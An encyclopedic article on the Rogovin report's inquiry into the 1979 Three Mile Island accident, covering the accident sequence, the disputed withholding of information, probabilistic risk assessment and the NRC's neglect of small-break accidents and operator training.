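# The Rogovin Report on Three Mile Island and the Failures of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

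## The accident and the inquiry that the NRC commissioned

The Rogovin report examines the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that had licensed the plant. The lawyers Mitchell Rogovin and George Frampton directed the investigation under contract to the NRC. The report appeared in January 1980 as *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public*. It concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management, not hardware. This conflicted with much of what the industry and the NRC believed: that such a severe accident was not credible, that the operators' mistakes explained this one, and that the NRC as then organised could manage safety.

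The NRC, headed by five commissioners, had taken over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of the holding company General Public Utilities (GPU), ran the plant's two reactors on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the state capital. Babcock and Wilcox had designed and supplied both reactors. Unit 2, where the accident happened, had been in commercial service for three months.

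### The accident

Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps drove water through the core, where uranium fuel inside zirconium alloy tubes heated it, and then through large pipes, called hot legs, to the steam generators. The heat passed there into a separate circuit of water, the feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The reactor's own water had to stay liquid at around 600 °F, which required a pressure of about 150 atmospheres. The pressurizer, a tall tank joined to one of the hot legs, maintained that pressure. It held water in its lower part and a cushion of steam above. A relief valve on top opened if the pressure climbed too high. If the relief valve failed, operators in the control room could shut a block valve in line with it.

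At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the feedwater stopped. The turbine shut down, the steam generators removed less heat, and the pressure in the reactor rose. Within seconds the relief valve opened and the control rods dropped into the core, which ended the chain reaction. So far the plant had behaved as designed, except for the backup feedwater supply. Its pumps started, but valves in their lines were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about six per cent of full power.

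The relief valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Reactor coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Engineers call a slow loss of coolant through a small opening a small-break accident, to distinguish it from the rupture of a large pipe.

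After two minutes the falling pressure started the emergency core cooling, and high-pressure injection pumps began to force water into the system. The operators then throttled the flow to a fraction of what the reactor needed, because the pressurizer gauge was rising towards the top of its scale. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system had begun to boil, and the steam pockets pushed water up into the pressurizer and towards the open valve. The gauge therefore rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel, and the operators had been trained above all not to let the pressurizer fill completely, since without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure.

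For a while the big coolant pumps removed enough heat by moving a mixture of water and steam through the core. They shook badly, and the operators switched them off in pairs to prevent damage. The last stopped at about 5:40. The core began to come out of the water shortly afterwards, according to the majority staff of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs in *Reporting of information concerning the accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). By about six o'clock the temperature readings clearly showed this. Uncovered fuel heats quickly, and hot zirconium reacts with steam to form zirconium oxide and hydrogen, which releases more heat.

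At about 6:20 a supervisor who had just come on shift suspected the relief valve, and the crew shut the block valve. That stopped the leak but did not refill the reactor. The staff tried one method of cooling after another through the morning and early afternoon. At 1:50 p.m. hydrogen that had escaped into the containment, the concrete building around the reactor, ignited and caused a sharp spike on the control room's pressure recorder. The operators did not have dependable cooling until the evening, when they got a main coolant pump running again. Little radioactivity reached the surroundings, though two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

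### The Special Inquiry Group

President Carter set up his own commission on 11 April under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The NRC's inspectors were already investigating the events at the plant. The NRC's commissioners still needed an examination of the agency itself, but an internal study would have persuaded few people. On 13 June 1979 they signed a contract with Rogovin's law firm in Washington. Rogovin had been special counsel to the director of the CIA during the congressional investigations of the mid-1970s, and Frampton had been a Watergate prosecutor. Neither man came from the nuclear industry.

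The commissioners promised the two directors independence in running the inquiry and reaching its conclusions. The Special Inquiry Group combined outside lawyers with a technical staff drawn largely from the NRC, and it hired 21 outside consultants. It took about 270 depositions under oath. The method mattered because an engineer questioned under oath by a lawyer, with a transcript, is less able to fall back on the agency's official account than one talking informally to a colleague.

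The inquiry's obvious weakness was that the NRC paid for it and lent most of the staff. Those employees would afterward return to managers whose decisions they had just judged. They also shared training and technical assumptions with the colleagues they questioned, which the five commissioners' promise of independence could not change. However, two outside directors controlled the text, and consultants could challenge the staff on technical questions. The Kemeny Commission also provided some protection, because it was investigating the same events with its own staff and would publish first, so a soft report on the NRC would have looked foolish by comparison. The severity of Rogovin and Frampton's criticism of the NRC is probably the best evidence that the agency did not capture the inquiry. But this evidence covers only the subjects they criticized, and it is weaker for questions on which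 the NRC's employees and the utility's had a common interest.

The two inquiries had overlapping mandates. Carter's order required the Kemeny Commission to make a technical assessment of the accident and to evaluate the utility's role, the emergency response of federal, state and local authorities, the NRC's licensing and inspection of the plant, and how well the public's right to information was served. The commission had about six months, and it reported in October 1979, calling for fundamental changes. The Special Inquiry Group had to establish what had happened and why, examine the conduct of the utility and the NRC before and during the accident, and identify deficiencies that needed correction. Its scope was narrower, since the public and the press were not its main focus, but its staff knew the inside of the NRC and could follow a safety question from one office to the next. It also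 had Kemeny's findings for its last months of work.

### How near the core came to melting

Nobody could look inside the reactor vessel in 1979, so the Special Inquiry Group judged how close the accident had come to a meltdown by calculating what would have happened had the block valve stayed open. The group estimated that coolant would have kept escaping, exposing more of the core, and that a substantial amount of the fuel would have begun to melt within 30 to 60 minutes. In the group's view, a newly arrived supervisor's suspicion about a valve had therefore prevented the badly damaged core from melting.

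That reading fitted what specialists believed at the time. Analysts had found very little strontium, tellurium or ruthenium in the reactor's coolant, and they inferred that the uranium fuel had stayed below its melting point. The first camera entered the vessel in 1982 and showed far more destruction than anyone had expected, but the first public disclosure that fuel had melted came only in early 1985. A year later Donald McPherson of the Department of Energy estimated that up to 70 per cent of the material in the core had turned to liquid, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates* (1986). He estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the fuel itself had melted, at about 5,100 °F. Much of the rest had begun to liquefy at around 3,050 °F.

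The gap between those figures is mostly due to chemistry. Molten zirconium dissolves uranium fuel at temperatures well below the fuel's own melting point, so a core can liquefy even if most of its fuel never gets hot enough to melt by itself. Later accounts generally include all the once-molten material in one figure. In a technical review of the accident, Rempe, Farmer and colleagues (2012) report that investigations found at least 45 per cent of the core had melted, and nearly 19 tonnes of it had relocated to the bottom of the reactor vessel. Of the 177 fuel assemblies, 42 still stood with their rods intact.

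So the melting that the group had treated as hypothetical actually happened that morning. Reconstructions put the main flow of molten material into the bottom of the vessel at about 7:45 a.m., well over an hour after the block valve was closed. Closing the valve was still right, and the damage would presumably have been worse otherwise, but it did not prevent substantial melting. The group's calculation, which must have alarmed many readers in 1980, was too optimistic about the state of the core.

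Safety analysts in the 1970s generally assumed that a large mass of molten core would burn through the steel vessel. The defuelling summary *TMI (Three Mile Island)-2 defueling conditions and summary of research findings* reports that the molten material threatened the vessel's integrity but the vessel remained intact. Prevention had thus failed more badly than Rogovin and Frampton knew, though the last barriers also performed better than the two had grounds to expect.

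### Whether the utility withheld information

On the day of the accident, officials in Washington and Harrisburg believed that the damage was modest. Whether the utility's managers had known it was worse became the most bitter dispute to come out of the accident. The dispute mattered beyond the managers' reputations because, as Morris Udall, chairman of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, pointed out in 1981, the regulatory system rested on the premise that plant owners would volunteer information affecting public safety. He wrote that the NRC had been "in the dark for more than two days" about the severity of the accident, while there was a substantial risk of a major release.

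The Special Inquiry Group found that the evidence did not establish that Metropolitan Edison's managers or other staff had wilfully withheld information, but it did not excuse their reporting. The information that left the control room that day was incomplete, sometimes late, and influenced by each person's view of the plant. But employees of the NRC and of Babcock and Wilcox had also been in the control room, and they too had sent incomplete or inaccurate accounts to their own organisations. The group could find no causes beyond confusion, poor communication and a failure to understand what the instruments showed, a failure that people away from the site partly shared. The argument is persuasive because the NRC's employees had no motive to protect the utility. However, staff borrowed from the NRC were least well placed to make this kind of finding, since it put the blame on a lack of understanding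 that the agency partly shared.

It did not settle the matter for the commissioners either. In an order to its inspection office in the spring of 1980, the NRC listed three reports that still needed a final conclusion. They concerned the high temperatures at the core exit, the pressure pulse in the containment, and a calculated dose rate of 40 rem per hour at Goldsboro, a town across the river, which measurements there did not confirm. The order told the investigators to rely as far as practical on existing interview transcripts. They finished in January 1981 and found no intentional withholding of information, though they faulted the utility for not being fully forthcoming with the state. Within days, Udall wrote to the NRC's chairman that the investigation did not adequately support its conclusions.

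In March, his committee's majority staff published their own conclusion that plant managers had not passed on information they understood to bear on the accident's severity. The staff also concluded that the managers had given state and federal officials misleading statements that made the situation seem milder and better controlled than the managers believed. Three Mile Island Alert (1984), a citizens' group that fought the restart of the undamaged Unit 1, later put some of the report's evidence before an NRC licensing board.

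Much of that evidence concerns 52 temperature sensors just above the fuel. The plant's computer printed question marks for any reading above 700 °F, so station manager Gary Miller asked for the voltages to be measured directly. Technicians did this between eight and nine in the morning. Nine of 51 sensors indicated more than 2,000 °F. One technician recalled that the instrument staff generally agreed that the core had definitely been uncovered. Ivan Porter, the engineer who had passed on Miller's request, gave conflicting accounts. He said that the readings were too scattered to believe, but he also said of one at 2,300 degrees, "I was afraid it was real." Miller said that the readings were hot enough to scare you. The House staff found no sign that they reached the NRC in the first few days, and a senior NRC safety official said that he first heard of them in May.

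At about 9:30 Miller told a colleague at the utility by telephone, "We don't know where the hell the plant was going," and added that no one had ever studied the cooling method then in use. The staff inferred from his knowledge of reactor theory that he probably understood by 9:00 that parts of the core had been uncovered.

The witnesses contradicted one another about the hydrogen burn. Joseph Chwastyk, a shift supervisor, recalled that he had recognised the pressure pulse as real, connected it with core damage and told Miller so. He and another supervisor, Brian Mehler, remembered an instruction not to start equipment in the containment building, apparently for fear of a spark, but from October 1979 Mehler was no longer sure that it had been given on the first day. Miller said that he had heard a noise but did not learn of the pulse until 30 March. The staff thought his recollection was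 probably "erroneous".

Some of these strands are stronger than others. Miller's words on the telephone show that he knew the plant was outside anything its procedures covered, and officials who heard only reassurance did not learn this. The case on the hydrogen burn depends on witnesses' memories, which changed in part over many months of repeated interviews. A call at about ten past four that afternoon fits the Special Inquiry Group's account rather well. The NRC's response centre asked for the core temperatures, and the person at the plant replied that the computer was printing question marks, perhaps because of a broken line. At nearly the same moment, the computer was printing two usable readings, both of which indicated superheated steam. The person at the plant sounds like someone who did not know what he was looking at. The NRC official who had asked for the temperatures already suspected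 superheated steam from the hot-leg readings, so the agency had some clues.

The House staff's conclusion and the Special Inquiry Group's do not flatly contradict each other, because the House staff's concerns what managers knew and failed to report, while the Special Inquiry Group's concerns whether anyone could prove a wilful decision to conceal it. The disagreement is over how much the people in the control room understood. Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, divided on this point at Udall's hearing of 24 February 1981. Milton Plesset found it incredible that the managers had not known what the temperatures meant, and called them incompetent and even dishonest. Carson Mark was inclined to think that they had not understood. He added that the NRC's own people could have seen the same things within a couple of days and had given no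 sign of doing so.

The dispute continued in 1984, by then over a message in which GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, had told Udall that no one at the time had interpreted the pressure pulse as a sign of core damage. Three Mile Island Alert expected the company to argue that the operators' training had not led them to think such a hydrogen explosion could occur, and answered that several other instruments had also indicated that the core was uncovered.

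## Small breaks, severe accidents and the meaning of "not credible"

Nobody at Unit 2 had the instruments or training to deal with a badly damaged core, because the NRC did not require a plant to be ready for one. To get a licence, a utility had to show that its plant could withstand a list of specified accidents, called design basis accidents. The most demanding was usually the sudden rupture of the largest pipe carrying reactor coolant. The Atomic Energy Commission had drawn up a scale of accidents in 1971 for environmental reviews. Class 1 covered trivial releases, Class 8 covered the design basis accidents, and Class 9 covered any more severe chain of failures. The agency accepted that a Class Nine accident could be disastrous, but considered it so improbable, or "not credible" in the language of licensing, that designers did not have to provide for it.

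The probability behind that phrase was largely a guess. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and arrived at about one in a million for each year that a reactor runs. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

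In 1975 the NRC was considering whether to require more instruments to help operators diagnose and control an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, objected, partly because the instruments would cover Class Nine accidents, which the design basis excluded. Industry opposition delayed the requirement. The same exclusion kept the worst accidents out of most decisions about siting and evacuation.

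Two further rules determined how the NRC examined a design. Under the single failure criterion, the designer had to show that the emergency equipment could cope with a design basis accident even if one of its components failed. The analysis normally did not consider a second, independent failure. The criterion applied to "safety-related" equipment, which the NRC considered essential to preventing or controlling such an accident. Reviewers examined this equipment closely and left most of the rest of the plant to the utility and its suppliers.

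The accident began in the condensate polishers, tanks of resin that clean the water on its way to the steam generators. They were not classed as safety-related, and regulators had left them alone. Workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in one of them when the polishers' valves shut, probably because water had got into the air line that controlled them. The feedwater pumps then stopped. Plants were expected to handle a loss of feedwater as an ordinary transient, so the NRC had little reason to ask how often the polishers might cause one.

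The relief valve was not safety-related either. Separate safety valves protected the reactor from excessive pressure if the relief valve failed to open, and operators could shut the block valve if it failed to close. But the relief valve stuck open and caused a small-break accident, as the President's Commission under Kemeny also found. Two pieces of equipment that the NRC had judged inessential to safety had produced the kind of accident that emergency core cooling was meant to handle.

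### Why small breaks got so little study

Rogovin and Frampton traced the neglect of such accidents to an inference that had seemed obvious to the NRC. A rupture of the largest pipe empties the reactor faster than any other leak, and the emergency core cooling must be able to make up that loss even after a single failure. A smaller hole loses water more slowly, so it requires less pumping. The NRC concluded that a plant that can survive the largest break can survive all the smaller ones, and that analysts need not spend much time on them.

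This claim is sound enough if the only question is how much water the pumps can deliver, but it is much weaker for the whole plant. After a large break, the pressure collapses and large low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small break, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps. The core then depends on the high-pressure pumps, which deliver much less water, and often on the steam generators to remove heat that the leak does not carry away.

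The larger difference is that a small break can last for hours, during which operators read their gauges, form a theory and act on it. In the first minutes of a large break, automatic equipment does nearly everything. The operators at Unit 2 could not have learned from studies of large breaks that a rising pressurizer gauge could mislead them, because a large break empties the pressurizer. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 had already produced the same misleading reading.

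A long accident also gives faults more time to combine. The single failure criterion did not cover the combination at Unit 2 of a stuck relief valve, blocked backup feedwater and throttled pumps, especially since the throttling was a human decision based on bad information.

In *Supplemental view*, his separate statement as a member of the Kemeny Commission, Thomas Pigford agreed that small-break accidents needed more analysis and planning, but he saw nothing in the facts of the investigation that showed reactors to be unsafe. He had a point, since discovering that a class of accident has been neglected does not reveal how often it will happen. That requires an estimate of probability, and the NRC had had one since 1975.

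### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first full attempt at quantitative risk assessment for nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Commission had started the work in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars.

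Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a loss of feedwater, and branches at each system that ought to respond. The branches show whether the reactor shuts down, whether the backup feedwater arrives and whether the relief valve closes again. Each path through the branches is a possible accident, and its probability is the frequency of the first event multiplied by the probability of each later success or failure, given what has already happened. The probability that a system fails comes from a fault tree, which starts from that failure and works backwards through everything that could cause it, down to relays, gaskets and human mistakes. A typical fault tree contained about 300 basic causes, and some 30,000 combinations of them would disable the system.

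The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. The main estimate was about fifty times the often-quoted figure of one in a million. Most of the difference came from small breaks and transients. Large pipe breaks, the accident at the centre of the licensing review, contributed about one in 200,000, or roughly a tenth of the estimated risk of a core melt.

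Human error and maintenance were also important in roughly half the systems. The team estimated that, in some circumstances, an operator would fail to open a manual valve about one time in a hundred, whereas a fault in the valve itself would leave it closed about one time in 10,000. Maintenance had a similar effect. A component that is out of service for one hour a week is unavailable about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is sixty times the figure for the mechanical fault. These findings gave reason to look for problems such as closed feedwater valves.

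But few people read the study for that. The separate executive summary compared the risk from a hundred reactors with other hazards. It put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing a thousand people at one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite. The NRC emphasized those comparisons in its 1975 announcement.

### The Lewis review and the NRC's response

Morris Udall distrusted the summary and wrote to the NRC, which then appointed a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. But they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and they were certain that its range of error was too narrow.

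One of their examples shows how arbitrary a calculation could be. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. The calculation took one failure in 10,000 for a single rod. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a trillion. If instead one failure in every hundred affected all the rods, the figure was one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two:

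√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, roughly 500 times higher, and there was no evidence for preferring one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

The team also made errors in the other direction, such as giving operators little credit for improvising solutions, as operators did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

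Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small breaks and human errors as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues found that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these adequate priority, which was their most important finding for Three Mile Island. They reported it in September 1978, a little over six months before the accident.

Rogovin and Frampton charged that the NRC had misread Lewis's criticism, treating an attack on the overall numbers as a reason to set the method aside. The agency's formal response was a fair reading of Lewis, which makes this charge hard to accept as it stands. In January 1979 the chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but supported "the extended use of probabilistic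 risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". They allowed the staff to use the method to rank accident sequences and gave it until the end of June to write detailed procedures.

The statement lists the study's failings and achievements as Lewis's group saw them, but it does not mention small breaks or transients, and it omits the complaint that the NRC had neglected the accidents the study ranked highest. The commissioners advertised the study's overall number in 1975 and disowned it in 1979. They did not draw attention either time to the ranking, which could have changed what inspectors and trainers worried about. The charge therefore fits the agency's use of the study better than its reading of Lewis. In any case, the ten weeks between the statement and the accident were too short for new procedures to have helped Unit 2.

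### What one accident says about a probability

It is tempting to say that the accident proved Rasmussen wrong. Lewis's group counted some 300 reactor-years of American experience with the largest reactors by September 1978. With around 70 reactors in service, the total would have been near 400 when the Rogovin report appeared. If the chance of a core melt is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years is

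1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 400/20,000 = 2 per cent.

Other rates give very different answers over the same period.

| Assumed chance per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 2% |
| 1 in 3,300 (the study's upper bound) | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 400 | 63% |

One accident cannot refute the study's estimate, which gave it a 2 per cent chance. It is still evidence against the estimate, because it is about sixteen times more likely if the true rate is one in 1,000 per reactor-year. Someone who had thought the study's figure ten times as plausible as one in 1,000 should favour the higher rate after a single core melt. Someone who had thought it a hundred times as plausible could still prefer the study's figure, by about six to one. How much the accident should change someone's view depends on how good the study's analysis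 seemed beforehand, and Lewis's group had questioned that analysis. A record with no melts would not have settled the question either, since even at one in 1,000 there was a two-thirds chance of no melt in 400 reactor-years.

It also matters whether we count core damage or core melts. Core damage means that the fuel has overheated and its cladding has failed. Core melt means that a substantial part of the core has liquefied, and Rasmussen's team assumed that the containment would then eventually fail too. The Special Inquiry Group believed that Unit 2 had escaped a melt. On that view, there had still been no core melts by January 1980, and the accident did not test the estimate directly. Since 1985 the count has been one, but that melt does not fit the team's assumption neatly, because the vessel and the containment held.

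Industry analysts had more confidence in the study. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, disputed Lewis's view of the error range. According to its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably quite pessimistic. A paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), used the operating record of American, foreign and naval reactors to argue that the core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. It appeared before the melting at Unit 2 was discovered. Even the institute's worst case, one in 5,000 per reactor-year, gives only an 8 per cent chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years.

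The average may also not have been the right number for Unit 2. Rasmussen's team had analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and applied the results to a hundred. The pressurized water reactor they analysed was a Westinghouse plant. Unit 2's Babcock and Wilcox steam generators held less water, so a loss of feedwater raised the pressure faster and was more likely to open the relief valve.

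### Adding risk assessment to the review

Rogovin and Frampton wanted the NRC to keep its design basis accidents and the single failure criterion and to add quantitative risk assessment. Analysts would look for the accident sequences that contributed most to the risk, and reviewers would then examine the equipment and human actions in those sequences, whether or not the equipment was labeled safety-related. This review would have included the relief valve. It might not have included the polishers, because a plant can lose feedwater in many ways and the polishers might have contributed little to the total risk.

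The two also wanted the NRC to reconsider its exclusion of Class Nine accidents. They thought it worth studying filtered venting, in which operators relieve a dangerous build-up of pressure in the containment by releasing gas through filters that trap most of the radioactive material. The old rules did not require anyone to consider such a system, because it is useful only if the core melts.

One objection to regulating by probability estimates is that they are too uncertain. A utility could choose favourable assumptions, obtain a reassuring figure and use it to resist an expensive change. Lewis's group had shown how easily that might happen, even with honest analysts. The report answered that the method could still find and rank weak points when the absolute figures were poor, and that the existing review would continue alongside it. This is convincing for comparisons within one plant, where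 many of the errors affect both figures. It is less convincing for accidents that the analysts never thought of, which appear in no ranking. But the old system also missed such accidents, and it too relied on an estimate of probability, because calling an accident "not credible" assigns it a very low probability without showing the calculation.

No calculation can determine how much risk the public should accept. Rogovin and Frampton thought engineers and regulators had been deciding this by default, and they wanted the President and Congress to decide it instead.

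### Safety goals and later practice

The NRC's commissioners answered the question themselves in a 1986 policy statement on safety goals. It proposed that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already faced, and no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer. Rasmussen's team had put the average American's chance of dying in an accident at one in 1,600 a year, which would make the first goal about one in 1.6 million. The same team had estimated the risk from reactors to people in their general vicinity at one in five billion. By these estimates the plants already met the goal some 3,000 times over, although the goal applies to people living much closer to them. Whether plants meet such a goal can be judged only as well as their risk can be estimated, and the commissioners made it an aim for the agency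 rather than a binding limit on individual plants. Congress has never set a number of its own, and the Atomic Energy Act still uses the phrase "adequate protection".

Severe accidents did become a regular subject of analysis. In 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every licensed plant to look for its vulnerabilities to them. NRC researchers also updated Rasmussen's work with a study of five plants, and in 1989 the agency formed a special committee to review the draft. Lewis's complaints about poor peer review had made such a review hard to avoid. Several European countries installed filtered vents, but in 2015, four years after the Fukushima accident, the NRC's commissioners decided not to pursue a filtering requirement for the American reactors most like those at Fukushima.

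In a 1995 policy statement, the commissioners came close to what Rogovin and Frampton had asked for. They called for more use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the traditional rules. A 2004 rule lets utilities sort equipment a second time by its importance to risk, so that a component without the safety-related label can receive more attention and a labelled one less. The rule is voluntary, and a large part of its appeal is the prospect of less work on labelled equipment, so the method can loosen requirements as well as tighten them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its general approach as "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

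The NRC has since faced the opposite criticism, that it guarded against the most remote risks without enough regard for the cost. President Trump gave this reason in May 2025 when he ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within eighteen months.

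## Why the report rejected "operator error" as an explanation

The crew at Unit 2 made the mistakes that ruined the core. If they had left the high-pressure pumps running, or shut the block valve in the first hour, the fuel would have stayed under water. Rogovin and Frampton accepted this, but argued that "operator error" was incomplete as an explanation because it did not show why licensed operators, with the training and instruments they had, thought it sensible to cut back the water.

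In August 1979, after a four-month investigation, the NRC's inspection office had found that operator error was the proximate cause of the accident. It believed the equipment and emergency procedures could have prevented serious damage if the crew had let the emergency core cooling work. Time's *Human error is to blame* contrasted the investigation with a film Metropolitan Edison was showing to tourists near the plant. The film attributed the accident to "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures".

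Each explanation suited the people who offered it. Blaming the crew left the NRC with less to answer for. The broader explanation, which blamed the equipment and others' failure to pass on information, was kinder to the operators, but it also left the utility with less to answer for and might help it recover some money. GPU later sued Babcock and Wilcox for failing to warn it of the danger and settled in 1983 for discounts worth $37 million. It also claimed some $4 billion from the NRC but lost.

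A proximate cause has earlier causes of its own, so the inspectors and the Special Inquiry Group could both be right. In effect, they disagreed about what needed fixing. If this crew was unusually bad, the utility could replace it and other plants could carry on as before, but if ordinary operators would have done the same thing, every similar plant was at risk.

The Special Inquiry Group judged the crew more harshly in Volume II, Part 3, its detailed technical account, than in Volume I, and evidence supports the harsher view. The temperature in the pipe leading from the relief valve reached about 285 °F, while an emergency procedure gave 200 °F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that he remembered a reading of around 230 and had discounted it because one of the valves had been leaking for some time and the pipe was always hot. That was an error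 of judgement, but by keeping the plant running with the leak, the utility had taught its operators to ignore the one reading that could have shown them what was wrong.

### The warnings that never reached the plant

The same valve failure had happened before, and other crews' responses are the closest thing to a test of the two explanations. In 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Westinghouse reactor in Switzerland. The pressurizer gauge rose while the pressure fell, and the operators worked out the cause and shut the block valve within a few minutes. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock and Wilcox plant in Ohio. That crew saw the gauge rise and cut off the high-pressure pumps, as the Unit 2 crew did eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse crew took about twenty minutes to find the open valve. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power,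 so the fuel produced little heat and was not damaged.

Davis-Besse was Rogovin and Frampton's best evidence against blaming the operators. Two crews at different utilities, with reactors and training from the same company, made the same mistake. The Swiss crew's success shows that operators could respond correctly, though it is hard to know how much of it was due to the crew and how much to a different plant.

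Several engineers saw the danger in what had happened at Davis-Besse. Joseph Kelly of Babcock and Wilcox proposed in November 1977 that the company tell its customers when operators could safely stop the pumps. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn, who was responsible for analysing the emergency core cooling, warned that the same events at full power might well have uncovered the core. He drafted instructions, but the department that dealt with customers worried that operators who followed them would fill the pressurizer completely, and it referred the question to another group of engineers. The question was still unresolved in March 1979, and the company had not sent the instructions.

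Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical study of slow leaks in Babcock and Wilcox reactors. He found that the pressurizer could look full while the reactor was losing water, which might lead operators to stop the pumps too early. His employer sent the study to Babcock and Wilcox in 1978, but no warning to the plants resulted. An internal NRC memo from January 1978 made the same point about misleading pressurizer readings. It went to engineers who reviewed applications for new plants, and they filed it. Nobody sent it to the plants already running. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had spent more than a year pressing his superiors about Davis-Besse, took his concerns to two commissioners six days before the accident.

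These documents were less conspicuous at the time than they look in hindsight, because engineers write many memos about possible problems, most of which never occur. But within about six months of the Davis-Besse incident, people at the reactor's maker, a large utility and the NRC had all described the trap in writing, and only a few dozen crews needed the information.

### Why nobody sorted the reports

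Utilities sent the NRC between 2,000 and 3,000 event reports a year, or roughly eight to twelve per working day. A small office could have read that many, though the volume is often given as the reason the agency missed the pattern. The NRC had no group with that job, although it had inherited one. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities*, recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission set up an Office of Operations Evaluation in 1972 to study event reports, and that the NRC dismantled it in a 1975 reorganisation. The agency then put most of its effort into reviewing designs and licensing new plants.

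The reports were also hard to use. Reporting requirements differed from plant to plant and did not separate important events from trivial ones. The system did not cover foreign incidents, and the NRC learned of the Beznau incident only after Three Mile Island. The utilities lacked the staff to study one another's experience and had no common organisation to do it for them.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC in 1978 for having no systematic programme for analysing operating experience and passing the lessons back to the plants. The commissioners asked for a briefing on the subject in February 1979, but the accident happened before the staff could give it.

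Later work suggests that a proper review of event reports would have left the NRC with far fewer to study closely. Analysts working for the NRC reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and published the results in 1982. They identified 169 precursors, meaning events that could have led to severe core damage if a few more things had gone wrong. That is fewer than one report in a hundred, or about fifteen a year. By then, however, the analysts knew what sort of event to look for, which the NRC's staff in 1977 mostly did not.

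### What the operators had learned

Because of their training, the operators at Unit 2 saw the rising water level in the pressurizer as more dangerous than the falling pressure. Instructors had warned them against letting the pressurizer fill, which they called "going solid". This was good advice in normal operation, because water hardly compresses, so a small change in temperature or pump flow can make the pressure jump when the pressurizer is full. During a loss of coolant, a full pressurizer is a minor problem compared with an uncovered core, but the training did not make this clear. Operators following the written procedure for a loss of coolant would also have expected the pressurizer level to fall.

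Babcock and Wilcox trained its customers' operators on a simulator in Virginia. The simulation stopped when the pressurizer filled, so operators never saw what a plant does afterwards, and they presumably learned to regard a full pressurizer as failure. The instructors also set few exercises with several unrelated failures at once. This matched the single failure criterion, but it gave operators little practice in diagnosis. They had learned to recognise named accidents and carry out the steps for each, but the symptoms at Unit 2 did not fit any accident they had rehearsed.

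None of this was unique to Metropolitan Edison. The NRC licensed the operators and set their examinations, but it did not certify their training courses or instructors.

### The control room and the Essex study

The control room had more than 750 alarms. Over a hundred went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the Kemeny Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The computer printed each alarm in turn, but the printer fell more than two hours behind.

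The control room had other faults besides the misleading relief valve light and the lack of a gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. Steam from the relief valve went into a drain tank, and the tank's rising pressure and temperature would have revealed the leak. But the tank's gauges and alarms were on a panel that faced away from the main console, so an operator had to walk behind the controls to read them.

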